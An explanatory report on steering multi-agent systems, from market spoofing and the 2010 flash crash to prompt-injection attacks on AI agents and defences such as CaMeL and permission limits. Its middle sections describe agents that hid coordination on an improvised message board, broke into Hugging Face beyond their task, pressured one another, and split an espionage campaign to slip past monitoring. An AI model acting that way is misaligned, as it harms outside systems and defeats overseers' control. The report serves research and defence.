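A modern futures market is a multi-agent system in which people and trading programs react to one another's orders. They can all see the order book, a list of open offers to buy or sell. If large sell offers pile up, other traders may expect the price to fall and lower their own prices. Spoofers exploit this reaction by placing large orders that they plan to cancel before anyone accepts them, then trading on the price change those orders produce.

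Navinder Sarao, trading from London, manipulated the price of the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, sued him in 2015. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) summarises the court order that ended the case, in which Sarao admitted the allegations. The court found that he had manipulated the price on at least 12 days between 2010 and 2014, and had tried to tens of thousands of times by April 2015. He also pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in a criminal case.

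Sarao's false orders could move the price only if other participants reacted to them. He could choose the direction of the move and roughly when it happened. This is a confirmed case of someone deliberately steering a real multi-agent system, though the effects the court described were mostly temporary price distortions while his orders were active. Like the sender of the TCP bursts, he had to keep acting to maintain the effect.

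### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash happened on one of the days when Sarao manipulated the price. The Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points within minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next 15 minutes. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and were back above $39 four minutes after the fall began.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, in which a mutual fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, when traders were already nervous. The program's target was to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If trading rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, its target for the next minute would rise from 1,800 to 9,000. It therefore sold faster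 when trading was busier, even if the other traders were only passing contracts back and forth.

| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The mutual fund's program starts selling |
| 2:40 | Sarao's program cancels its orders |
| About 2:42 | The steep fall begins |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts E-mini trading, with offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts left |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes |
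| 2:55 | The E-mini is back at its price before the steep fall |

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders didn't change their usual trading pattern when prices fell. Together with the slower market makers, who also buy and sell throughout the day, they never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they couldn't absorb a sale of 75,000. A market can therefore reach an extreme state even when its busiest programs trade as usual.

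### How much did the spoofing contribute?

Sarao's program ran for more than four hours that day. It kept several very large sell offers a few price steps above the best offer and changed its orders over 81,000 times. The large offers were worth between $170 million and over $200 million, and made up 20% to 29% of the sell offers in the book. The program sold only 81 contracts, compared with about 35,000 that the mutual fund's program had sold by 2:45.

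The CFTC (2015) alleged in its complaint that this pressure had helped create the conditions for the crash. In its order, the court found that Sarao contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, and cited an official finding that the imbalance helped drive buyers away, which contributed to the crash. Sarao's admission doesn't settle how large his contribution was, because he couldn't see why other traders' programs acted as they did.

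Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, think it "highly unlikely" that his spoofing caused the crash. They analysed every change to the order book, millisecond by millisecond, and found that imbalances far from the best price had little or no relationship with later price movements, and that any effect was tiny. In their simulation, the mutual fund's sale and the nervous market were enough to explain the crash.

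This is hard to reconcile with the court's finding that Sarao successfully manipulated prices on at least 12 days, although he also used other kinds of spoof orders. Aldrich and colleagues also concede that some programs may have reacted to orders deep in the order book, and that this could have driven other traders away. Nobody can rerun the day without Sarao, and the designs of the trading programs are secret.

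Another reason for doubt is that Sarao tried to manipulate the price tens of thousands of times over the following years, yet Aldrich and colleagues describe the flash crash as unique in the history of US share markets. Spoofing may have made a crash slightly more likely when the market was already fragile, but it clearly wasn't a reliable way to cause one. Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if the crash wouldn't have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. He could create a small distortion when he wanted to, but there's no good evidence that he could cause a crash at will.

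### Five seconds without trading

The halt at 2:45:28 was automatic. Many traders leave stop orders, which sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The exchange's software pauses trading when such a cascade would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or about half a percent. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. An auction then sets a new starting price.

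Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and many people credit the halt, but Aldrich and colleagues point to another possible cause. Since about the start of the crash, reports of trades in a fund that tracks the same index had been arriving later and later. Shortly after the halt, the delay reached 90 seconds and the reporting system began to mark these trades as late. The recovery followed immediately. Traders who had withdrawn because the data made no sense may have come back once they could tell which prices were old.

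Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and the halt may have been necessary for the data problem to clear. Because the two possible causes occurred so close together, the flash crash is weaker evidence that trading halts work than it first appears. The halt also covered only the E-mini. Some individual shares kept falling after 2:45, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

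### Demonstrations against agent products

Researchers have repeatedly taken over commercial language-model agents, but usually one at a time. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, NVIDIA researchers showed that an attacker could run programs on developers' computers by planting material where the developers' AI tools would find it, without needing a second agent.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The security company Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake a user's click and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar, because the assistant's software never checked whether the click came from a person. This attack also targeted a single agent.

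*Double Agents* (AI Now Institute, July 2026) presented an attack on coding agents that people use to look for security flaws. According to the institute's *Exploit Brief*, the attacker hides misleading text and a malicious program in a software library. When a user asks the agent to check the library's security, the agent runs the program on the user's computer. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code with three models and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Newer models have since come out.

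Both products were in a mode where a second AI component decides which commands can run without the user's approval, so the attack got past a checker as well as the agent. It didn't spread from one agent to another. The most important result for groups of agents is that the researchers tailored the attack to Claude Code and it worked on Codex without any changes. Unlike the studies of correlated errors, this directly shows a malicious input fooling models from two companies, though one example can't show how common such inputs are.

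The AI Now Institute also cites a real attack. The maintainer of jqwik, a widely available tool for testing software, added a hidden instruction telling other people's coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents didn't detect it. Again, the attack targeted each agent separately.

The hijackings by Triedman and colleagues needed more than one agent, but the researchers attacked systems they had built themselves, not one a company was using. Microsoft Research came closest to attacking a working company system with the self-spreading message on its internal platform. That test shows that steering is possible on a live network, at least for researchers whose own company runs it.

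### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Without any outsider telling them to, some found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, and hundreds went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

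Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

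Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had worked out how to calculate the answers from public information, but believed an automated grader would read their records and reject answers obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents had picked up the idea of a check from a paper about the test and repeated it on the message board, so hundreds of them worked for days on an attack that couldn't improve their scores.

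One agent had an unusually large influence. It arrived about ten hours after the main board began, explained that it had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, and received the founder's notes. While it was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters to find agents for experiments that would probably ruin those agents' tasks. The recruiters sometimes pressed agents hard, arguing that those agents had nothing left to lose.

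OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example of one agent changing another's decision. An agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but paused after reasoning that this was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second had no authority to give it. Control-flow hijacking exploits the same misplaced trust.

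Other agents resisted. Some read the board, described the activity as unethical and left. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering. Some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The figure therefore doesn't show that the board could persuade 90% of agents in general to attack a company. OpenAI had also trained models to work with other agents, and it thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of this training.

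The test conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off several safeguards. It later found that its normal ChatGPT instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and warn that it made mistakes and often adopted the agents' perspective.

An attacker who could write to the board might have been able to exploit this, perhaps by posing as a coordinator. But the attacker would first have needed access to the package store inside OpenAI's network, and nobody has tested how the agents would have responded to an impostor. The incident is strong evidence that agents can lead one another into an unsafe state, but only indirect evidence that an outsider could steer them into a particular one.

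The board was also hard to get rid of. OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the package store on 6 July, but agents had set up new ones by the end of 8 July. They still had a shared store, impossible tasks and a tendency to look for help.

Anderson describes a similar incident during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs that were meant to be separate. Again, the agents influenced one another without an outside attacker.

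### Attackers with their own agents

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for an espionage campaign. In Anderson's account, the group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents carried out. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect that the tasks were parts of an attack.

The case confirms that agents outside the laboratory can contribute to harm they might have refused if they had seen the whole plan. Hagag and colleagues found the same weakness in groups where an orchestrator gave specialists small steps. But GTG-1002 set up the agents and gave them their goal, so it didn't have to enter someone else's group, win its trust or redirect work already under way. The campaign therefore used a multi-agent system to carry out a real attack, whereas most steering experiments study attacks on such systems.

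### Criminals and states

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of criminals or a state steering a victim's group of language-model agents. Newer reports of agents breaking into websites don't describe one either. *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian health statistics website, but during another internal evaluation. In Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (2026), Dave Gerry, who runs the security company Bugcrowd, predicts that AI agents will themselves become victims of hacking.

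A victim might not recognise such an attack. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the first message board. According to OpenAI, staff who investigated an alert on 27 June also found agents communicating this way, and decided that the test could continue. The company did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July. If a leading AI company took that long to understand what its own agents were doing, a business with fewer records could easily mistake agents steered by an attacker for agents that had made an error.

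## How can a study show that interaction between agents caused the harm?

To show that interaction between agents caused the harm, researchers have to change the interaction and see whether the harm changes. Even a complete record of the attack may not be enough, because a single agent might have made the same mistake with the same document.

### Four roles for interaction

Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a security failure. The examples in the table are illustrations from a company whose agents handle invoices.

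| Role of interaction | Example | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (the weakness is inherited from one agent) | An agent obeys a hidden line in an invoice and leaks a file | Give a single agent the same invoice, task and tools |
| Amplification | The agent passes the line on, and five others leak their files too | The same, but also measure how far the harm spreads and how long it lasts |
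| Creation by combination | Two harmless-looking fragments become an instruction when a planner merges them | Test each fragment alone, then both together |
| Failure defined only for groups | A hostile member corrupts a vote on a payment | Keep the vote and replace the hostile member with an honest one |

The last role needs a different kind of comparison. A single agent can't hold a vote, so removing the other members would remove the property that the attack violates. Researchers have to keep the vote and change something else, such as who the members are or whether they can read one another's reasons before voting.

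To show that harm can come from combining fragments, Yang and colleagues point to *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, which tested single fragments as well as the complete attack. Without the single-fragment tests, the study couldn't have ruled out that one fragment caused the harm by itself.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers send the same fake invoice to three arrangements of agents and run each one 100 times. A single agent pays it in 40% of runs, and a group pays it in 60%. When the researchers remove one link between two members of the group, the rate falls to 40%.

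The group is therefore more vulnerable to this attack than the single agent, and the extra failures depend on the link. Chance is unlikely to explain the 20-point difference, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 34 points. With 20 runs of each arrangement, the interval would run from about −10 to 50 points, so the researchers couldn't be sure that the link mattered.

The link may have been responsible for more than a third of the group's failures, because a link can prevent failures as well as cause them, for example by letting one agent warn another. If the link never prevents a failure, 20 of the 60 failures depended on it. If it prevents all 40 failures that happen without it, all 60 depended on it. The three percentages are compatible with any number from 20 to 60.

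The result also doesn't show that the other links are harmless, because the attack may have to cross several of them. Removing a link may reduce fraud only because the group can no longer pay anyone, so the researchers also need to report how many genuine invoices each arrangement handles.

Finally, they need runs without an attacker. Suppose these gave the following results:

| Arrangement | Failures under attack | Failures without an attacker | Added by the attack |
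|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Group | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Group without the link | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

Here the link makes the group less reliable but doesn't amplify the attack, which raises the failure rate by 30 percentage points in every case. If the intact group failed only 10% of the time without an attacker, the attack would raise its failure rate by 50 points, and the link would be amplifying the attack.

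### What existing studies compare

Yang and colleagues audited 44 studies whose main purpose was to evaluate the security of groups of language models. Of these, 21 examined a failure that a single agent could also have, but only six included a single-agent comparison. The other 15 show that an attack works on a group, but not whether a single agent would have failed just as often. In 36 of the 44 studies, including some of the 21, at least one effect had no meaningful single-agent version. Only 12 of the 36 varied the relation between agents that was supposed to matter, for instance by removing connections.

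*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025), one of the six studies with a single-agent comparison, also shows why a success rate alone is a poor guide to the cause. Groups of agents built with two frameworks, Magentic and LangGraph, both carried out the same harmful request. In Magentic, the planner recognised the danger, but the agent doing the work saw only a small step and completed it. In LangGraph, the planner missed the danger. One agent refused the job, so the planner gave it to another agent, which did it. Each run counts as one success for the attacker, but a developer would have to fix a different problem in each.

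Hagag and colleagues ran an experiment close to the worked example, though it isn't among the 44. They kept the harmful tasks and scoring rules fixed, changed how the agents were arranged, and recorded where each attempt stopped. The table covers their 100 browser tasks with GPT-4o.

| Arrangement | Refused during planning | Refused later | Began but didn't finish | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
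| One agent | 75% | 1% | 14% | 10% |
| Orchestrator and one assistant | 94% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 45% | 2% | 22% | 31% |
| Four specialists talking freely | 78% | 4% | 11% | 7% |

Most of the extra harm with an orchestrator and specialists comes from fewer refusals during planning. But each specialist also had fewer tools than the single agent, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of interaction from the effect of dividing up the tools. Small differences in the last column mean little, because results of 7% and 10% are only three tasks apart. A spot check of the logs also disagreed with the scoring in 7% of cases, though the researchers corrected the errors they found.

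Twenty of the 44 audited studies used full records of each run, but only one of them reported which events depended on which. Yang and colleagues recommend testing any suspected path by replaying the run or removing a step. Because language models' responses vary, researchers would have to repeat each replay many times.

The set of agents was fixed in 42 of the audited studies, and the other two let agents create new agents only to a limited extent. The studies therefore provide little evidence about attackers who join under many identities, or about whether expelling a hostile agent ends its influence.

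The survey lists 11 established studies on how hostile content spreads and persists, but only four on redirecting a group's aims, and it describes those four as adjacent evidence. Steering by other agents was among the most common settings in the 44 evaluations, so a lack of opportunity doesn't explain the gap. Spread is probably just easier to measure, because researchers can count the agents that repeat a sentence.

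### Why success rates can't be ranked

Thirteen of the 44 studies calculated an attack success rate, but they didn't all count the same thing. Suppose two studies each send a group of agents 20 hostile messages per run, and each message has the same independent chance of succeeding. One study reports the share of messages that succeed, and the other reports the share of runs with at least one success.

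| Study | Reported rate | Rate per message | Rate per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 64% |
| B | 30% | 1.8% | 30% |

Anyone who ranked the systems by the reported rates would conclude that B's was the more vulnerable, when in fact A's was.

The average number of compromised agents can also hide differences between attacks. One attack might take over a single agent out of ten in every run, while another takes over all ten in one run out of ten. Both compromise 10% of agents on average. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the "blast radius", the number of agents compromised from one entry point, and the number of steps the attack travels. The average blast radius is the same for these two attacks, so a study would have to report how it varies between runs to distinguish them.

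How a study defines success also matters. In the *TAMAS* tests, colluding agents had low success rates partly because Kavathekar and colleagues didn't count a run as a success if only one of the two agents did its part.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined an earlier paper on getting single models to answer harmful requests. That paper had reported 89% success for its new method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 attempts at each request and the old one had one. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times to an old Llama 2 model, without any special method, they got a harmful answer to 83% of the requests.

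Errors in scoring can also create differences that don't exist. If a judge recognises a share $r$ of real successes and wrongly counts a share $w$ of failures as successes, a true success rate $a$ appears as

$$ra+w(1-a).$$

Two systems that both fail half the time can appear to fail at different rates. With $r=0.9$ and $w=0.3$, the first appears to fail 60% of the time. With $r=0.76$ and $w=0.16$, the second appears to fail 46% of the time. The judge is right in 80% of cases for both systems, so reporting its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. This could easily affect comparisons between groups and single agents, because a group's records are usually longer and harder to judge.

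### Measuring when a system fails

A success rate shows how many runs failed by the end, but not when. To measure an attacker's control over timing, researchers would have to compare the distribution of failure times with and without the attacker. Medical statisticians use survival analysis for this kind of data. Here it would track the share of runs that haven't failed yet and the hazard, which is the chance that a surviving run fails at the next step.

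In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) applied the method to 84,540 runs without an attacker. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward or wait for a larger one, and taking the small reward counted as failure. Letting some agents see what others had chosen hardly changed how often they failed, but in 5% of their failures, the agent's explanation mentioned the other agents' behaviour. Researchers who relied on these explanations might have blamed social influence for failures that would have happened anyway.

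*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains that the simplest survival model has a constant hazard, meaning that a run that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing at every step. If the hazard is 1% per step, half the runs have failed after 69 steps. An attacker who raises it to 5% cuts that to 14. Runs then tend to fail sooner, but the attacker still has little control over when a particular run fails.

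To show that an attacker can choose the moment, a study could have the attacker name a target period in advance. Here is an invented example with steps 9 to 11 as the target:

| Condition | Failed within 20 steps | Failed in steps 9–11 |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 20% | 3% |
| Attack A | 60% | 9% |
| Attack B | 60% | 50% |

Both attacks have the same success rate, but only B concentrates the failures in the target period. The researchers should then repeat the test with a different target, such as steps 14 to 16. If attack B's failures still cluster around step 10, the system's own routine probably determines the timing, perhaps because it makes payments around then.

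Researchers also have to account for runs that end before anything fails. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) studied single models under repeated attack. In the conversations that had drifted furthest, half the models had failed after about four rounds. In those that had drifted least, most were still consistent when the test stopped at around eight rounds, so their time to failure is unknown. Averaging only the observed failures would make such systems look weaker than they are. The same problem arises when a study measures how long a failure lasts after the attacker stops, since some systems won't have recovered by the end of the experiment.

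### Attackers who adapt

Most evaluations of agents use a fixed attack, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), but real attackers can study a defence and adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this to 12 defences for language models, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences. For two of them, a fixed set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time.

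The same thing can happen in groups. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) tested a filter on agents that exchange internal numerical data instead of text. The filter checked for data of unusual size. When the attackers kept their data the same size as the honest agents' data, the filter missed the malicious agent in all 65 test cases.

A low success rate under an adaptive attack is better evidence, but only if the attack is strong. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a defence that works outside the model, and reports that the attack success rate fell from 4.2% with a fixed attack to 2.6% with an adaptive one. That is encouraging, but an adaptive attacker can always reuse the fixed attack, so a good one should do at least as well. The drop may be due to chance, since there were only three runs, or the adaptive search may have been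 too weak to find the defence's flaws.

An average failure rate doesn't show how much an attacker can gain by choosing inputs or retrying. Suppose two systems each fail on 20% of attempts. In the first, one input in five always works and the rest never do, so an attacker who can practise on a copy will find one that always works. In the second, every input works 20% of the time, so an attacker who can retry will almost certainly succeed within 49 attempts.

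In the worked example, the 40% failure rate after the researchers removed a link applies to an attack designed for the intact group. An attacker who knew the link was gone might send the invoice by another route and bring the rate back to 60%. To measure how much protection removing the link gives, the researchers would have to let the attacker search for a new attack after the removal. They should also put as much effort into attacking the single agent as they put into attacking the group. Otherwise the group may look more vulnerable only because they tried harder to break it.

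## Can limits on authority, information and connections block these attacks?

Software outside the language models can limit what each agent may do, which data may influence an action, and which agents may call one another. Developers can set these limits before a run or enforce them while the agents work. The limits can block an attack even if nobody recognises the text as hostile, because an attacker whose document persuades an agent still has to find a path that the software permits.

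### Permissions and signatures

Under least privilege, each agent gets only the permissions its job requires. In the six-agent system of *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, for example, the agent that retrieves documents can't run code. A gateway outside the model enforces these limits, so even a fully compromised agent can't use another agent's tools directly. But it can still ask that agent to use them, so agents also need to be able to tell who is making a request and on whose behalf.

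Signatures offer only partial protection. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, a 2026 experiment, the agents shared a secret key. A valid code on a message proved that some holder of the key had produced it, but not that the user's original authorisation was unchanged.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a supplier's web page, and the page contains a false request for payment. The browsing agent reports the request to the orchestrator, which passes it to the payment agent. The payment agent pays because the orchestrator has permission to request payments. Every handoff is valid, but the user authorised only a summary. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem. Agents shorten or lose the user's request as they pass work along, and the final action may carry a credential that identifies the software but not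 the user.

The usual proposal is that authority can shrink but never grow as agents pass it on. Write a grant as $\gamma=(C,O)$, where $C$ is the set of permitted actions and $O$ the set of conditions attached to them. An agent may pass on $\gamma'=(C',O')$ only if

$$C'\subseteq C \quad\text{and}\quad O'\supseteq O.$$

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that no chain of such steps can exceed the original grant as long as an enforcement point verifies each step, because a subset of a subset is still a subset. In the example, the user's grant covers only reading one page, so the payment fails however many agents repeat the request.

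These checks are fast. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a test on 5,400 generated chains in which verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per handoff. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a stricter version that traces each request back to the original grant, checks at every handoff that nobody has revoked the authority, and limits how many times agents can pass it on.

Writing the original grant of authority is harder. If a company lets its agents pay any approved invoice up to £5,000, paying a fake invoice for £1,200 is within the grant at every step.

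### Labels that follow data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and copies it to anything computed from that data. Let $\ell(x)=0$ if $x$ is trusted and $1$ if it isn't. Then

$$\ell\big(f(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big)=\max_i \ell(x_i),$$

so a note that combines a manager's email with an outsider's invoice is untrusted. Software can then refuse any sensitive action that depends on untrusted data.

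CaMeL, a design from 2025, also prevents untrusted data from choosing the next action. A language model turns the user's request into a program before the agent calls any tools. An interpreter runs the program and checks where each value came from before letting a tool act. A document can supply a value, such as an amount, but can't add a step. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the design doesn't require developers to inspect or retrain the model. It also warns that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, whose error handling and flexible data types make it hard to give strong guarantees about information flow.

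*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) labels data as, for example, a credential or private information, and keeps the labels attached as agents delegate work to one another. It holds back irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until it has checked the whole path. This can block a leak in which one agent reads a password, another rewrites it and a third sends it out, even if each step looks harmless.

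Across four benchmarks, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. The groups still completed 89% to 92% of ordinary tasks, compared with 94% to 97% without it. When the researchers disguised the harmful requests with known jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's safeguards), 19% to 32% of attacks succeeded. The rules for blocking an action are fixed, but a language model assigns many of the labels, and a wrong label can let an attack through. The checks added an average of 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow.

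### Fixing which agent may call which

Control-flow rules limit the order in which agents can act. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes ControlValve, a 2025 defence against hijackings like those of Triedman and colleagues. During planning, a language model uses only trusted information to draw a graph of the permitted calls between agents and write a rule for each link. During the run, ordinary software rejects any call that isn't in the graph. A second language model then judges whether each remaining call follows the rule for its link.

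Summarising a web page requires no code, so the graph needn't include a link to the coding agent. A hijacking that depends on that link would fail, however convincing the page was. But if the user wants the agents to download data and analyse it with code, the graph has to include the link. Protection then depends on the written rule and the judge. If the planning model writes too loose a rule, attackers can exploit it throughout the task.

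Memory can also carry an attack from one task into the next. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), a set of demonstrations by a security company, includes a web page that plants a false user preference in an agent's memory. Under this preference, the agent should send any code it finds to the coding agent. When the user later asks for a summary of another page, the agent sends that page's code to the coding agent. A fresh graph for the second task could block the call to the coding agent, but only if the planning model doesn't treat the saved preference as trusted.

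### Security at the cost of finished tasks

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on single agents that handled banking, messaging and travel. It tested an attack with fixed wording and one that changed its wording over six rounds, based only on whether each attempt had worked. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, an old model on which attacks often succeed.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
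|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard: filter for hostile text | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Progent: limits on tools | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT: planned calls, with a model judging departures | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE: checks on where values came from | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The filter failed once the attacker could reword the text, but CaMeL kept working. Across all five models tested, CaMeL let through at most 1.8% of attacks, but the agents completed only 26% to 53% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63% to 90% without a defence. In the table, ROPE and Progent strike a better balance between blocking attacks and completing tasks, although some of the researchers who ran this comparison also developed ROPE.

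The benefit also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the adaptive attack succeeded only 1.8% of the time without any defence. CaMeL reduced that to 0.5%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 70% to 40%. A company might reasonably accept that loss for large payments but not for most other work. A more persistent attacker would probably have succeeded more often against the undefended agent, so the comparison may understate CaMeL's value.

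Plans made in advance work much less well when the next step depends on what the agent finds. In *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), agents had to take steps such as fetching a login code from an email halfway through a purchase. CaMeL blocked every attack but completed none of the 60 tasks on any of the four main models. With GPT-4o, DRIFT completed 30% of tasks and let through 0.8% of attacks. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of tasks, and 38% of attacks succeeded.

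*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) did better on the same benchmark by checking each action as it came up. For example, if a user wants to buy the same shirt again, the agent may read an email to get a login code, but the product it buys must come from the user's order history. An advertisement in the email therefore can't add diet pills to the order. When the software blocks an action, it tells the agent which rule the action broke and which data the agent may use. With the model Qwen3 235B, the agent completed 61% of tasks and no attacks succeeded. Ending the run at the first violation, instead of explaining it and letting the agent continue, reduced completed tasks by 36 percentage points.

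These results are promising, but the defence would probably work less well in practice. A language model wrote rules for each known task and the researchers checked them by hand, which would be difficult for a company whose users can ask for anything. Some hostile text was in the same document as information the agent needed, so the system also used a language model to look for instructions. The attack's wording was fixed, and an attacker who changed it might get past that check.

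### Four defences on a six-agent system

The comparisons of CaMeL and DRIFT used single agents. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy tested several limits on a group of agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 50 hostile texts on each of 14 routes and recorded how often an agent acted outside its role. The table groups the routes by where the hostile text entered.

| Defence | User's request | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
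|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on text entering and leaving each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Permissions limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring for unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

No single defence covered every route. Signatures, for instance, did nothing against hostile text in tool results, because they don't show whether a document's content is trustworthy. Together, the four defences cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 31.2% is the first row's average weighted by the number of routes, but the same calculation gives about 3.2% for the last row, so one of the published figures may be wrong.

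Signing messages between agents has a surprisingly large effect, given that a compromised agent can still sign its output. Paul and Nandy say that receivers quarantined unsigned messages, so the result may depend on the test attacks being unable to produce a valid signature. An attacker working through a compromised agent might do much better.

These results come from one system with six fixed roles, running on models from 2024. For each route, the researchers reported the highest success rate among three models, so the baseline may overstate the risk for any one of them. They refined the hostile texts to get past the agents' standing instructions but didn't adapt them to the new defences. The defences added 4.7% to the running time, and the text check wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. The paper doesn't report how many ordinary tasks the protected group completed.

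The experiment is good evidence that these defences cover different routes and work better together, but another company's rate could be far from 4%. CaMeL's task completion fell to zero when researchers moved it to a benchmark with less predictable work, and Paul and Nandy's results could change just as much in a group of agents with different roles and tools.

### Connections, membership and models

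Removing connections can slow the spread of a hostile message, but Hagag and colleagues found that the safest layout depends on the task. Connections also carry warnings, such as the privacy manifesto on Microsoft's network. Filtered averaging needs a well-connected network to reach agreement, so removing connections to slow a hostile message may make a group worse at outvoting hostile members.

Yang and colleagues describe methods that remove connections gradually or concentrate protection on the most critical ones. It's unclear how well these methods work for other tasks, models and layouts. Cutting a connection can't remove false information that agents have already saved.

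Limits on admission address attackers who join under many identities. A defender could, for example, tie each vote to a verified organisation. Agents that members create should share their creator's vote, so that a compromised member can't gain votes by creating more agents. Researchers have hardly tested such limits, though, because most evaluations fix the set of agents in advance. Verification also keeps out legitimate newcomers who can't prove who they are, and it doesn't stop an honest member from obeying a hostile document.

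Using different models may help, because the same attack can affect them very differently. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) ran one attack 36 times on each of four models. The attack compromised 69% of runs with Claude 4.5 and none with Claude 4.6. But in every run under two of the three test conditions, Claude 4.6 still gave the attacker's website a description of its role.

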